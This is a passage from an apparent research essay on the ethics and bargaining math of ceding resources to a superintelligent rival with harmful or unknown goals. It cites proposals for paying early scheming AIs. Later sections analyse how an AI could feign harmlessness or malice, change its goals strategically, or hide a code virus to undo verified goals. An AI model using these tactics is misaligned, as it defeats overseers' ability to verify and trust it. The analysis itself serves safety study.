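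That leaves Margalit's exception for preventing much worse cruelty. With the odds of war used earlier, the rival would accept no less than 32% of all resources. Ceding that much leads to the same expected amount of torment as fighting, and ceding more increases it. Because the exception covers only preventing cruelty, it doesn't apply on these numbers.

The exception could apply to a rival that dislikes risk. If the rival's utility is the square root of its share, it will settle for a share of 0.13, and the deal then prevents more than half of the expected torment. The exception might also apply if we compare the deal with losing the war, which would give the rival 0.8, rather than with the average result of fighting.

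Margalit is less strict about deals under threat. When asked in 2009 about inhuman regimes with nuclear weapons, he said that a deal might be acceptable if the weapons amounted to coercion, but not otherwise, and that he had no general recipe. A rival that threatens war unless it gets its galaxies is using coercion. Coercion also reduces the human side's responsibility (RF) in Lepora and Goodin's formula. If RF is 0.5 instead of 1, the blame for ceding the 10 galaxies falls from 15 to 7.5. It shouldn't fall to 0, because a civilization that would probably win the war has more choice than a bank teller with a gun to their head. Lepora and Millum similarly think that a threat of death can excuse a doctor's complicity, but that doctors should accept moderate risks to avoid being complicit.

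### Standing aside, handing over and supplying

The human side can cede resources by leaving unclaimed galaxies uncontested, handing over galaxies it already holds, or supplying the rival with energy or technology. Many philosophers think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, although consequentialists deny that the difference matters in itself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains.

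*Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (Woollard, 2019) discusses Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland's proposal to add a third category, enabling harm, to doing and allowing harm. If Sue pushes a cart and it rolls down a hill and injures Bill, she does harm, because an unbroken causal process connects her push to his injury. If the cart is already rolling and she could stop it by putting a rock in its way, but doesn't, she allows harm. If a rock is already in its way and she removes it, she enables harm. Her action is relevant to Bill's injury, but no causal process runs from her through the cart to him. Barry and Øverland think people must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it.

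If the human side leaves an unclaimed galaxy alone without a treaty, it allows whatever the rival does there but may contribute nothing to it, so it may not be complicit. This is like not putting a rock in the cart's way. Promising not to contest the galaxy is different if the human side would otherwise have fought for it, because the promise removes an obstacle, as Sue does when she takes away the rock. Even if the human side never meant to fight, its promise might let the rival build fewer warships and more torture chambers. Margalit wouldn't excuse the human side for merely standing aside in such an agreement, since he warns against agreeing "even passively" to a cruel regime.

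Handing over a galaxy that the human side already holds is a clearer case of enabling, because the human side's defenses were keeping the rival out. Woollard thinks it matters who owns the barrier. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped, and a parked car would stop it. If the car is Victor's and Bob drives it away, Woollard thinks Bob does harm to Victor. It would be less serious if the car were Bob's. The future victims in an empty galaxy own no defenses, so the human side withdraws only its own. But if people already live in the galaxy and have built its defenses, giving those up would be more like driving away Victor's car. Margalit notes that the Munich Agreement required Czechoslovakia to give up its defenses against Germany, although Czechoslovakia was not a party to it.

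It's harder to say whether the human side does harm or only enables it when it supplies energy or technology. Barry and Øverland say that in simple cases, an unbroken causal process is a transfer of energy and momentum from the agent to the victim. Taken literally, this might mean that supplying power to the rival's torture chambers counts as doing harm, while supplying a blueprint for them only enables it. This seems like the wrong place to draw the line. Woollard doubts that energy is the right test, since passing a law can also be part of an unbroken sequence. And whether the rival receives power or a blueprint, it still has to decide to torture someone.

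Lepora and Goodin's factors for measuring a contribution are more helpful here. The human side can cut off energy at any time, but it contributes anew every day that it doesn't. It can't take back technology once the rival has understood it.

Giving the rival technology can also do more harm than giving it territory. Suppose the rival has 32 galaxies and does 3 units of harm with each. A human invention that doubles the harm the rival can do per galaxy adds 96 units, as much as ceding another 32 galaxies would. The human side might be tempted to offer the invention because sharing it wouldn't require giving up any galaxies. If the rival were a paperclip maximizer, an invention that doubled its output would only produce twice as many paperclips.

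### If the rival isn't a moral agent

Complicity requires someone else to do wrong, and perhaps an AI can't. Lawford-Smith points out in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?* that natural disasters cause harms that would be injustices if someone inflicted them deliberately, but we don't hold the disasters responsible. If a superintelligence, like an earthquake, isn't a moral agent, there may be no wrongdoer for the human side to help.

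The formula doesn't include how blameworthy the wrongdoer is. Lepora and Goodin describe a case in which Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim kills a woman, and Jim does it. Jim's act is worse than Sam's, but Jim acts under duress, so Sam is more to blame. A helper's blame therefore depends on how bad the wrong is, not on how blameworthy the wrongdoer is. Excusing an AI because it didn't choose its goals doesn't excuse the people who gave it galaxies.

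This reply works if the AI is an agent with an excuse. If it isn't an agent at all, "complicity" may be the wrong word, but that doesn't help the human side. Someone who opens a dam above a village can't blame the water. If the AI is like the water, whoever supplies it with galaxies is solely responsible for what happens there, and Lepora and Goodin think doing wrong oneself is worse, other things being equal, than contributing to someone else's wrong. If the human side merely fails to stop the AI, it is more like someone who doesn't hold back a flood. The analogy with water is weak, though, for a rival that can understand moral arguments, negotiate and keep its promises.

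### If the rival would take the galaxies anyway

A weaker party can't easily excuse doing harm itself by saying that its agreement makes no difference because the rival would get the galaxies regardless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Howard-Snyder, in which an SS officer called Franz tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time, but that doesn't make Franz any less guilty.

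The excuse has more force for a helper, because the size of the contribution affects the blame. Lepora and Goodin measure how central a contribution is by how many of the possible ways the wrong could happen require it, weighting each way by its probability. They judge this in advance, so a backup assassin still contributes even if the first assassin's shot turns out to be fatal, because it might not have been.

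If war would give the rival a particular galaxy 32 percent of the time, ceding it makes a difference in the other 68 percent of cases, so the centrality of ceding it is about 0.68. If the human side had only a 1 percent chance of winning, and war destroyed only 1 percent of resources, the rival would get the galaxy 98 percent of the time without a deal. The centrality would then be 0.02, and the human side would hardly be complicit.

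The 0.68 figure applies to a single galaxy. The deal also protects other galaxies that the rival might have won in a war, so the total expected torment stays the same if the rival gets 0.32 of everything. The human side would be complicit in what happens in the galaxies it cedes, but it could cite the galaxies it keeps as part of its justification.

Some philosophers think people can be complicit in a wrong without making any difference to it. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, argues that people are to blame for collective harms in which they knowingly participate, whether or not they causally contribute. Lepora and Millum hold that a doctor who agrees to attend a waterboarding session is complicit even if she never intervenes, because others can plausibly take her presence as an endorsement. On these views, signing a treaty with a torturer could be wrong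 even if the torturer was certain to get everything it asked for anyway.

### Refusing for the sake of clean hands

Some people would refuse to sign because they don't want to be the ones who hand over the victims. Bernard Williams defended a similar attitude in his 1973 essay "A Critique of Utilitarianism". In his example, George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, could get a job researching chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he turns the job down, someone else will take it and pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Utilitarians would tell George to take the job. Williams objected that taking it would require George to treat the convictions on which he has built his life as just one consideration among many. He thought each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, beyond our responsibility for what we could stop others from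 doing.

Williams didn't think integrity always comes first. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot 20 captives, and their captain offers to release 19 if a visitor shoots the other one. Williams supposed the visitor should do it, but he didn't think this was as obvious as utilitarianism makes it seem.

Consequentialists reply that refusing in such cases protects your conscience at other people's expense. If the visitor refuses, 19 more people die so that he can avoid being a killer. If the human side refuses to cede 0.32, the resulting war brings as much expected torment as ceding would, and a fifth of all resources is lost. Lepora and Goodin likewise deny that moral integrity always required aid organizations to refuse complicity in the Rwandan camps.

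The reply is especially strong against someone who negotiates for a whole civilization. George mostly risks his own family's income, but a negotiator who walks out commits billions of other people to a war. The negotiator doesn't have to approve of the rival to sign, and one who signs reluctantly is like George in Lepora and Millum's adaptation of Williams's example. They compare George, who takes the job as a last resort to pay his bills, with Henry, who takes it to make chemical warfare more effective, and they think George acts better even though both do the same work.

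Even people who would accept such a compromise disagree about whether they would be doing something wrong. Lepora and Goodin think that contributing to a lesser evil is still an evil, and that good intentions are no reason to deny this. Biggar thinks that if a compromise is right all things considered, the person who makes it has reason for regret but not guilt.

The consequentialist reply also depends on how much the rival gets. If the rival demands 0.35 and *c* is 3, the human side still does better by signing than by fighting, but only because the extra good lives outweigh the extra torment. A negotiator who refuses to go above 0.32 in that case is reducing the expected number of victims, and isn't just trying to avoid personal complicity.

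## What terms could guard against a rival whose goals are harmful or unknown?

In the cases so far, the human side knows what the rival wants and bargains only over how much the rival gets. A real negotiator might not know the rival's goals, and could also bargain over what the rival does with its share. Proposals to pay misaligned AIs that are still too weak to take over come closest to working out such terms.

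### Paying AIs that are too weak to win

In *Making deals with early schemers*, Redwood Research imagines an AI that does most of a company's software engineering in 2028. The AI is a schemer, which hides its misalignment and works against its developers when it thinks it can get away with it. It has little hope of seizing power, and its more capable successors will probably have different goals. The company therefore offers to pay the AI for demonstrating its misalignment, giving up sabotage and pointing out security holes. The money goes to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, because AIs can't legally own property or sign contracts.

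The AI may spend the money on anything it wants "as long as it isn't harmful", and the trustees may not break the law or endanger humanity on its behalf. Most of the money stays in escrow until the world is stable and people have better tools for checking whether the AI kept its side of the deal. Redwood guesses that most things AIs might want are unrelated to human values rather than opposed to them. It therefore expects the price of granting an AI's wishes to be a bigger obstacle than their content.

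The harmlessness condition is important because the payment might otherwise fund what humans want to prevent. *Making Credible Deals With AI* (Potham, 2026) suggests that a company could donate to causes that further the AI's goals. This seems fine if the AI wants a particular theorem proved, but not if it wants suffering, because the donation would then help cause that suffering.

Giving an AI even a small share of resources without restrictions can be a mistake if its goals are bad enough. Suppose that a later AI has a 20 percent chance of taking over and filling the universe with paperclips. An early AI offers to help halve this chance in exchange for 1 percent of all resources if humans stay in control. Without the deal, the future is worth 0.8 on average. With it, the future is worth 0.9 × (0.99 − 0.01*c*), where *c* is the early AI's disvalue ratio, so the deal is worth making only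 if *c* is below about 10. If the later AI would do as much harm as humans would do good, the limit rises to about 21.

An AI might also have a mixture of harmless and abhorrent goals. The humans could then offer to satisfy only the harmless ones. Payment in kind is safer than money, which the AI can divert to its abhorrent goals. If the AI wants paperclips, for example, the humans can make them and keep control of the factory, so they know how the resources are used.

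A reader who commented on Redwood Research's proposal suggested making the payment depend on the AI's values. An AI that values resources linearly would get a lot, since nothing less would persuade it, and an AI satisfied with few resources would get little. This saves money, but the payment then depends on how much the AI wants, regardless of the harm it would do. An AI that wanted to cause as much torture as possible would get the largest offer unless the condition about harmless spending also applied.

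There is very little evidence on how AIs respond to offers like these. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want to do, and offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice if it objected. The model accepted more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But offering money made no more difference than offering a chance to take the objection to Fish, who works on the welfare of Anthropic's models, so it's unclear whether the model wanted the money at all.

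### What changes with an equal

Redwood limits its proposal to AIs with at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining lasting control over the future. One of the proposal's co-authors writes in a short summary that AIs powerful enough to take over probably won't want such a deal. Mohseni writes that Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who want AIs to have the right to own property and make contracts, also set aside the most capable AIs, which may not need anything from humans.

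A rival roughly as strong as the human side can demand far more. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* points out that an AI might not believe an offer of half the universe.

Escrow also stops working between two superintelligences. Redwood's schemer has to wait for its money because humans hold it and will judge the AI's conduct later. Unless the two superintelligences build an enforcer together, they have no third party to hold the galaxies, and neither will later be in charge and able to judge the other's conduct.

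Equally powerful rivals, though, can check each other's offers better than an AI can check a company's. Potham explains that a company controls an AI's training data, context and web search results, so the company could have forged any contract or website it shows the AI. A rival superintelligence with its own telescopes can at least check that the galaxies it has been promised exist.

### When the rival's goals are unknown

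Suppose the human side is 99 percent sure that its rival makes paperclips, but there is a 1 percent chance that the rival would do 100 times as much harm with each galaxy as humans would do good. The average *c* is then 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1. In the earlier model of war, where the human side has a 60 percent chance of winning and fighting destroys a fifth of all resources, the value of both war and a deal falls linearly as *c* rises, so the human side can treat the average as if it were certain. The largest share it should cede falls from 0.52 to 0.42, the same as for a rival that definitely has a *c* of 1.

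| Chance that *c* is 100 | Average *c* | Most worth ceding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.52 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 0.34 |
| Certain | 100 | 0.32 |

If the human side cedes 0.42 and the rival makes paperclips, the future is worth 0.58. If the rival is the harmful one, the future is worth 0.58 − 42 = −41.42. Even a 1% chance of the second outcome cancels most of the value of the first.

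The possibility that the rival is better than expected doesn't help nearly as much as the possibility of disaster hurts. A rival that uses galaxies half as well as humans do has a *c* of −0.5, and one that uses them just as well has a *c* of −1. Unless the rival would do better than humans, *c* can't go below −1, but it can go up to 100 or 10,000. If we give the rival in the example a 50 percent chance of being half as good as humans and keep the 1 percent chance of disaster, the average *c* only falls from 1 to 0.75.

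This makes the answer depend on probabilities that nobody can estimate. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a rival with a *c* of 10,000 also gives an average of 1. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the average is 10 and the human side should cede no more than 0.34. It's hard to see what evidence could distinguish those two chances, and the experiments on malicious language models can't. On a lexical view, where torture makes *c* infinite, any chance that the rival would torture someone makes the average infinite.

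Even so, the most the human side should concede never falls below 0.32 when it doesn't know the rival's goals, and 0.32 is also the least the rival will accept. If the human side can get a deal at 0.32, it should sign without worrying about which rival it has.

The rival's identity matters if it asks for more. Suppose it demands 0.45. The human side would accept if it knew the rival was a paperclip maximizer and fight if it knew the rival was the harmful one. If it doesn't know, it should fight, because the deal is worth 1 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.10 and war is worth 0.16. It will then usually be fighting a paperclip maximizer whose deal it should have accepted. Finding out the rival's goals before deciding would raise the human side's expected value from 0.16 to about 0.23. Reliable information about those goals is therefore worth about 7 percent of the reachable universe to the human side, enough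 to justify a large inspection effort.

### Paying for a harmless use

The human side could also offer the rival more galaxies on condition that it uses them harmlessly. Let *k* be what the rival gets, by its own standards, from using a galaxy harmlessly, as a fraction of what it would get from using that galaxy as it pleased. To make up for one unrestricted galaxy, the human side has to offer 1/*k* galaxies with the restriction. An unrestricted galaxy costs the human side 1 + *c*, made up of the good it gives up and the harm the rival does. The restricted ones cost 1/*k*, since the rival does no harm with them. The restriction is therefore the cheaper way to pay when

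*k* > 1/(1 + *c*).

If *c* is 3, the restriction leaves the human side better off only when *k* is above 0.25. Ceding 0.32 without restrictions leaves the human side with a total value of −0.28. With the restriction, it has to cede 0.40 if *k* is 0.8, which leaves it with 0.60, and 0.64 if *k* is 0.5, which leaves it with 0.36. If *k* is 0.32, it has to cede everything, for a total of 0. In the model this is still better than −0.28, although the people now alive would presumably insist on keeping one or two galaxies. If *k* is even lower, ceding every galaxy with the restriction would still give the rival less than ceding 0.32 without it.

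The condition is easiest to meet for rivals that cause suffering as a side effect. A paperclip maximizer whose workers suffer could use workers that don't, perhaps with slightly lower output. But the restriction may not be worthwhile if there is little suffering to prevent. In the earlier example where a thousandth of each galaxy ran miserable minds, *c* was 0.001, so *k* has to be above 0.999. A human side that only adds up welfare should then tolerate the miserable workers if doing without them would cut paperclip output by 1 percent. If *c* were 0.1, the restriction would be well worth a 1 percent loss.

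An AI whose goals narrowly miss good ones may also be a good trading partner. If it fills galaxies with depressed minds because its idea of happiness is slightly wrong, it might value happy minds almost as much. Its *k* would then be close to 1, and a modest concession could be enough to get it to create happy minds instead.

None of this works on a rival that wants real suffering. It would reject actors, recordings or robots that only scream, because nobody would be suffering. For this rival *k* is 0, so no number of harmless galaxies makes up for a single harmful one. Giving it a harmless second goal hardly helps. If it also likes stamps, but values a galaxy of stamps only a tenth as much as a galaxy of torment, then filling every reachable galaxy with stamps would be worth 0.1 to it, less than the 0.32 it expects from war.

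A rival that is merely spiteful might be easier to satisfy, because what it wants depends on what its enemies dislike. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a paperclip maximizer that expects to meet hostile agents and visibly changes its goals so that it loathes green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which is what it wanted before the change. Humans might try the same trick if they could learn to dread something harmless, but the dread would have to be sincere, and their descendants would then live in a universe full of things they dread.

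### Looking harmless and looking dangerous

Both kinds of terms give the rival a reason to misrepresent itself. A commenter on Redwood Research's post asked whether a malicious AI, EvilBot, would sometimes pretend to be a merely strange one, CrazyBot. It would if people refused to deal with EvilBot or offered it less. In the galaxy model, a torturer can get up to 0.52 if it passes for a paperclip maximizer, but barely more than 0.32 if it admits what it wants.

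If the human side offers a larger share in return for restraint, CrazyBot has a reason to pretend to be EvilBot. Suppose there is again a 1 percent chance that the rival is harmful, with a *c* of 100, and that its *k* is 0.5. The human side offers 0.64 with a restriction to a rival that says it is harmful, and 0.32 to one that says it makes paperclips. If the human side could tell them apart, this would be worth 0.68 in 99 percent of cases and 0.36 in the rest, or about 0.677 on average. But a paperclip maximizer would claim to be harmful and get 0.64, since it loses nothing by accepting a ban on torture. The human side then ends up with 0.36 whoever the rival is.

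The human side would get the same result by ceding 0.32 to every rival without restrictions. All the benefit of preventing the torture goes to paperclip makers who would never have tortured anyone. If every rival claims to be harmful, making concessions in exchange for restraint is worthwhile only if *k* is above 1/(1 + *c*), using the *average* *c*. That threshold is 0.5 here, but it would be 0.01 if the human side knew that its rival was the harmful one.

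Proposed deals with weaker AIs have the same problem on a smaller scale. Transformer points out that an AI offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its past scheming might decide to scheme and save the evidence. A company could instead promise that any AI that helps it will be paid enough not to regret helping. But a ruthless paperclip maximizer gives up more by cooperating than a staple maximizer that never wanted to hurt anyone, so it gets more money. This is unfair to the staple maximizer and gives it a reason to become more ruthless.

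### Changing goals to get better terms

A rival might actually change its goals instead of pretending to have different ones. An AI normally wants to keep its goals, but Miller and colleagues argue that it can want to change them if it cares how other agents treat it, those agents can at least partly observe its goals, and it expects the change to lead to a better result by the standards of its old goals. Suppose two agents have to agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that has changed itself so that it would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80. If both agents have done this, they both get nothing.

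The same trick could work with galaxies. Suppose a paperclip maximizer gives itself a real desire for suffering, so that it now values a galaxy of paperclips half as much as a galaxy of torment. If the human side gives it 0.64 of the galaxies in exchange for restraint, the rival fills them with paperclips, making twice as many as it could expect from a war. If the human side refuses, they go to war, and the rival fills whatever it wins with torment instead of paperclips. Judged by its original goal, the rival gains from the change if it thinks the human side is more than 50% likely to agree. The human side's willingness to make such deals can therefore lead a rival that was harmless by human standards to become a terrible one.

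The human side could announce that it won't make concessions to any goal the rival adopted in the hope of winning them, which amounts to refusing to give in to a kind of threat. To enforce this, it would need to know both what the rival's goals are and how the rival came to have them.

An AI that wants paperclips can adopt a cruel goal that it expects never to act on, but bad terms for harmful rivals are much less likely to make a torturer give up its cruelty for paperclips. If it stopped wanting suffering, it would get none, however many galaxies its new self received, so the change would be a disaster by its old standards. It might agree to a mixture, such as caring half about suffering and half about paperclips, but it would still be very dangerous to others.

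Repeated goal changes could also turn a harmless rival into a harmful one by accident. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each changes its goals to care equally about both objects. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, detests paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because, under their mixed goals, the extra thumbtacks make up for having no paperclips. The former paperclip maximizer has now voluntarily adopted a goal of detesting paperclips. It could have prevented this by committing, when it first changed its goals, to refuse any later change that its original goal would reject. A human side that signs a treaty with a paperclip maximizer might want a similar clause limiting how the maximizer's goals may change.

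### Can anyone check the rival's goals?

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study how to get useful work out of AIs whose goals and abilities are both unknown. Their analysis relies on the fact that an AI can hide a capability but can't fake one. For example, an AI can pretend to be unable to prove a theorem, but it can't pretend to be able to.

A rival doesn't seem able to prove its goals through its actions. A torturer can make paperclips for a thousand years, and a paperclip maximizer can build a torture chamber to show that its threats are serious. Both acts use up resources, so they are some evidence of the rival's goals, but a rival that hopes to gain a tenth of the universe can put a lot of resources into misleading evidence.

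Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could prove its goals by showing its code. If the code also contains military secrets, several AIs could submit theirs to a program that reveals their goals and nothing else. A rival that expects this might redesign itself to be easier to read. A rival that spans many light-years has to keep its code in many places, which makes the code harder to hide.

If such a test exists, refusing to take it is suspicious. A paperclip maximizer has a good reason to take it, because proving its goals raises the most the human side will cede from 0.42 to 0.52. If half of all paperclip maximizers took the test, the chance that a silent rival is harmful would double to about 2 percent, and the most the human side would cede to a silent rival would fall to 0.39. The remaining paperclip maximizers would then have an even stronger reason to take the test. If 99 percent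 of them took it, a silent rival would be as likely as not to be harmful. Economists call this process unraveling.

Unraveling can stop early if honest parties have other reasons to keep quiet. Miller and colleagues describe an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will destroy the castle if it knows the castle is weak, leave if it knows the castle is strong, and only raid the fields if it isn't sure. If the AI is known to be incapable of lying, it announces that the castle is strong whenever this is true, so its silence reveals weakness, and it loses the castle half the time. It may do better if everyone knows it can lie and nobody believes it, because the attacker then stays unsure and only raids the fields. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer might refuse inspection to hide a weak fleet, and the human side would be wrong to conclude that it was a torturer.

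Even an AI that passes a test of its goals might not keep those goals. Miller and colleagues warn that an AI could hide a virus in its own code, then really change its goals to win others' trust, and the virus would later change them back. The new version of the AI would not want this and would search for the virus, but it might not find it. Redwood expects many misaligned AIs to be quite unsure what they would value after thinking about it for longer, so even a rival that honestly says it wants paperclips could reflect for a million years and decide it wants something else.

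### Checking what happens in the ceded galaxies

Because goals are hard to verify and may change, it might be better to restrict what the rival does, whatever it wants. This works only if the human side can rely on the restriction. For example, suppose the rival with a *c* of 3 and a *k* of 0.5 receives 0.64 in exchange for using it harmlessly. If there is a 20 percent chance that it breaks its promise and uses all of this for harm, the deal is worth 0.36 − 0.2 × 1.92, or about −0.02. That is still better than the −0.28 from ceding 0.32 with no restriction. If the chance is 50 percent, the deal is worth −0.60, which is worse than even the −0.48 from war. Since a rival that breaks the restricted deal has twice as many galaxies to use for harm, that deal is better than the unrestricted one only if the rival has at least a two-thirds chance of keeping its promise.

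Some promises are much easier to check than others. Transformer notes that an AI's promise not to kill us seems impossible to verify, while a company can check at once whether an AI has revealed a real flaw in a safety test. A promise that nobody in a galaxy will suffer would also be very hard to verify. Inspectors would have to examine every computation, which the rival could encrypt, and even an inspector who saw everything might not know which computations involve suffering.

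A limit on total computation would be easier to enforce, since computers use energy and give off heat. It would suit a paperclip maximizer quite well, because finished paperclips don't compute anything. If harm is proportional to computation, limiting a rival to a thousandth of the computing it wants would lower its *c* from 100 to 0.1. The limit protects the human side without anyone having to decide what counts as suffering. But it would be very unattractive to a rival whose harmless goals need a lot of computing, such as finding as many prime numbers as possible.

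Distance makes any inspection difficult. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light-years away, so if the rival broke the rules there, astronomers in the Milky Way would learn of it 2.5 million years later, and any fleet they sent would take at least as long to arrive. The human side could station inspectors inside the ceded galaxies, but if they could only report violations, the same delays would apply. The inspectors would need to be able to stop violations themselves, which means keeping an army in every galaxy the rival receives. The rival may reasonably see that as preparation for an attack.

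The human side also has to be able to punish any violation it finds. Mohseni compares relations between humans and AIs to partnerships between species, where each partner can prevent exploitation only if it can withhold something the other needs. The human side has this leverage over a schemer waiting for money in escrow. It doesn't have it over a rival that already has its galaxies, unless it can still threaten the rival or supplies something the rival wants.

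Ceding the galaxies a few at a time would keep some of this leverage. If the human side hands over the 0.64 in eight equal parts and inspects each before ceding the next, a rival that cheats immediately controls only 0.08 and does 0.24 units of harm instead of 1.92. But a patient rival can behave well until it has received the last part.
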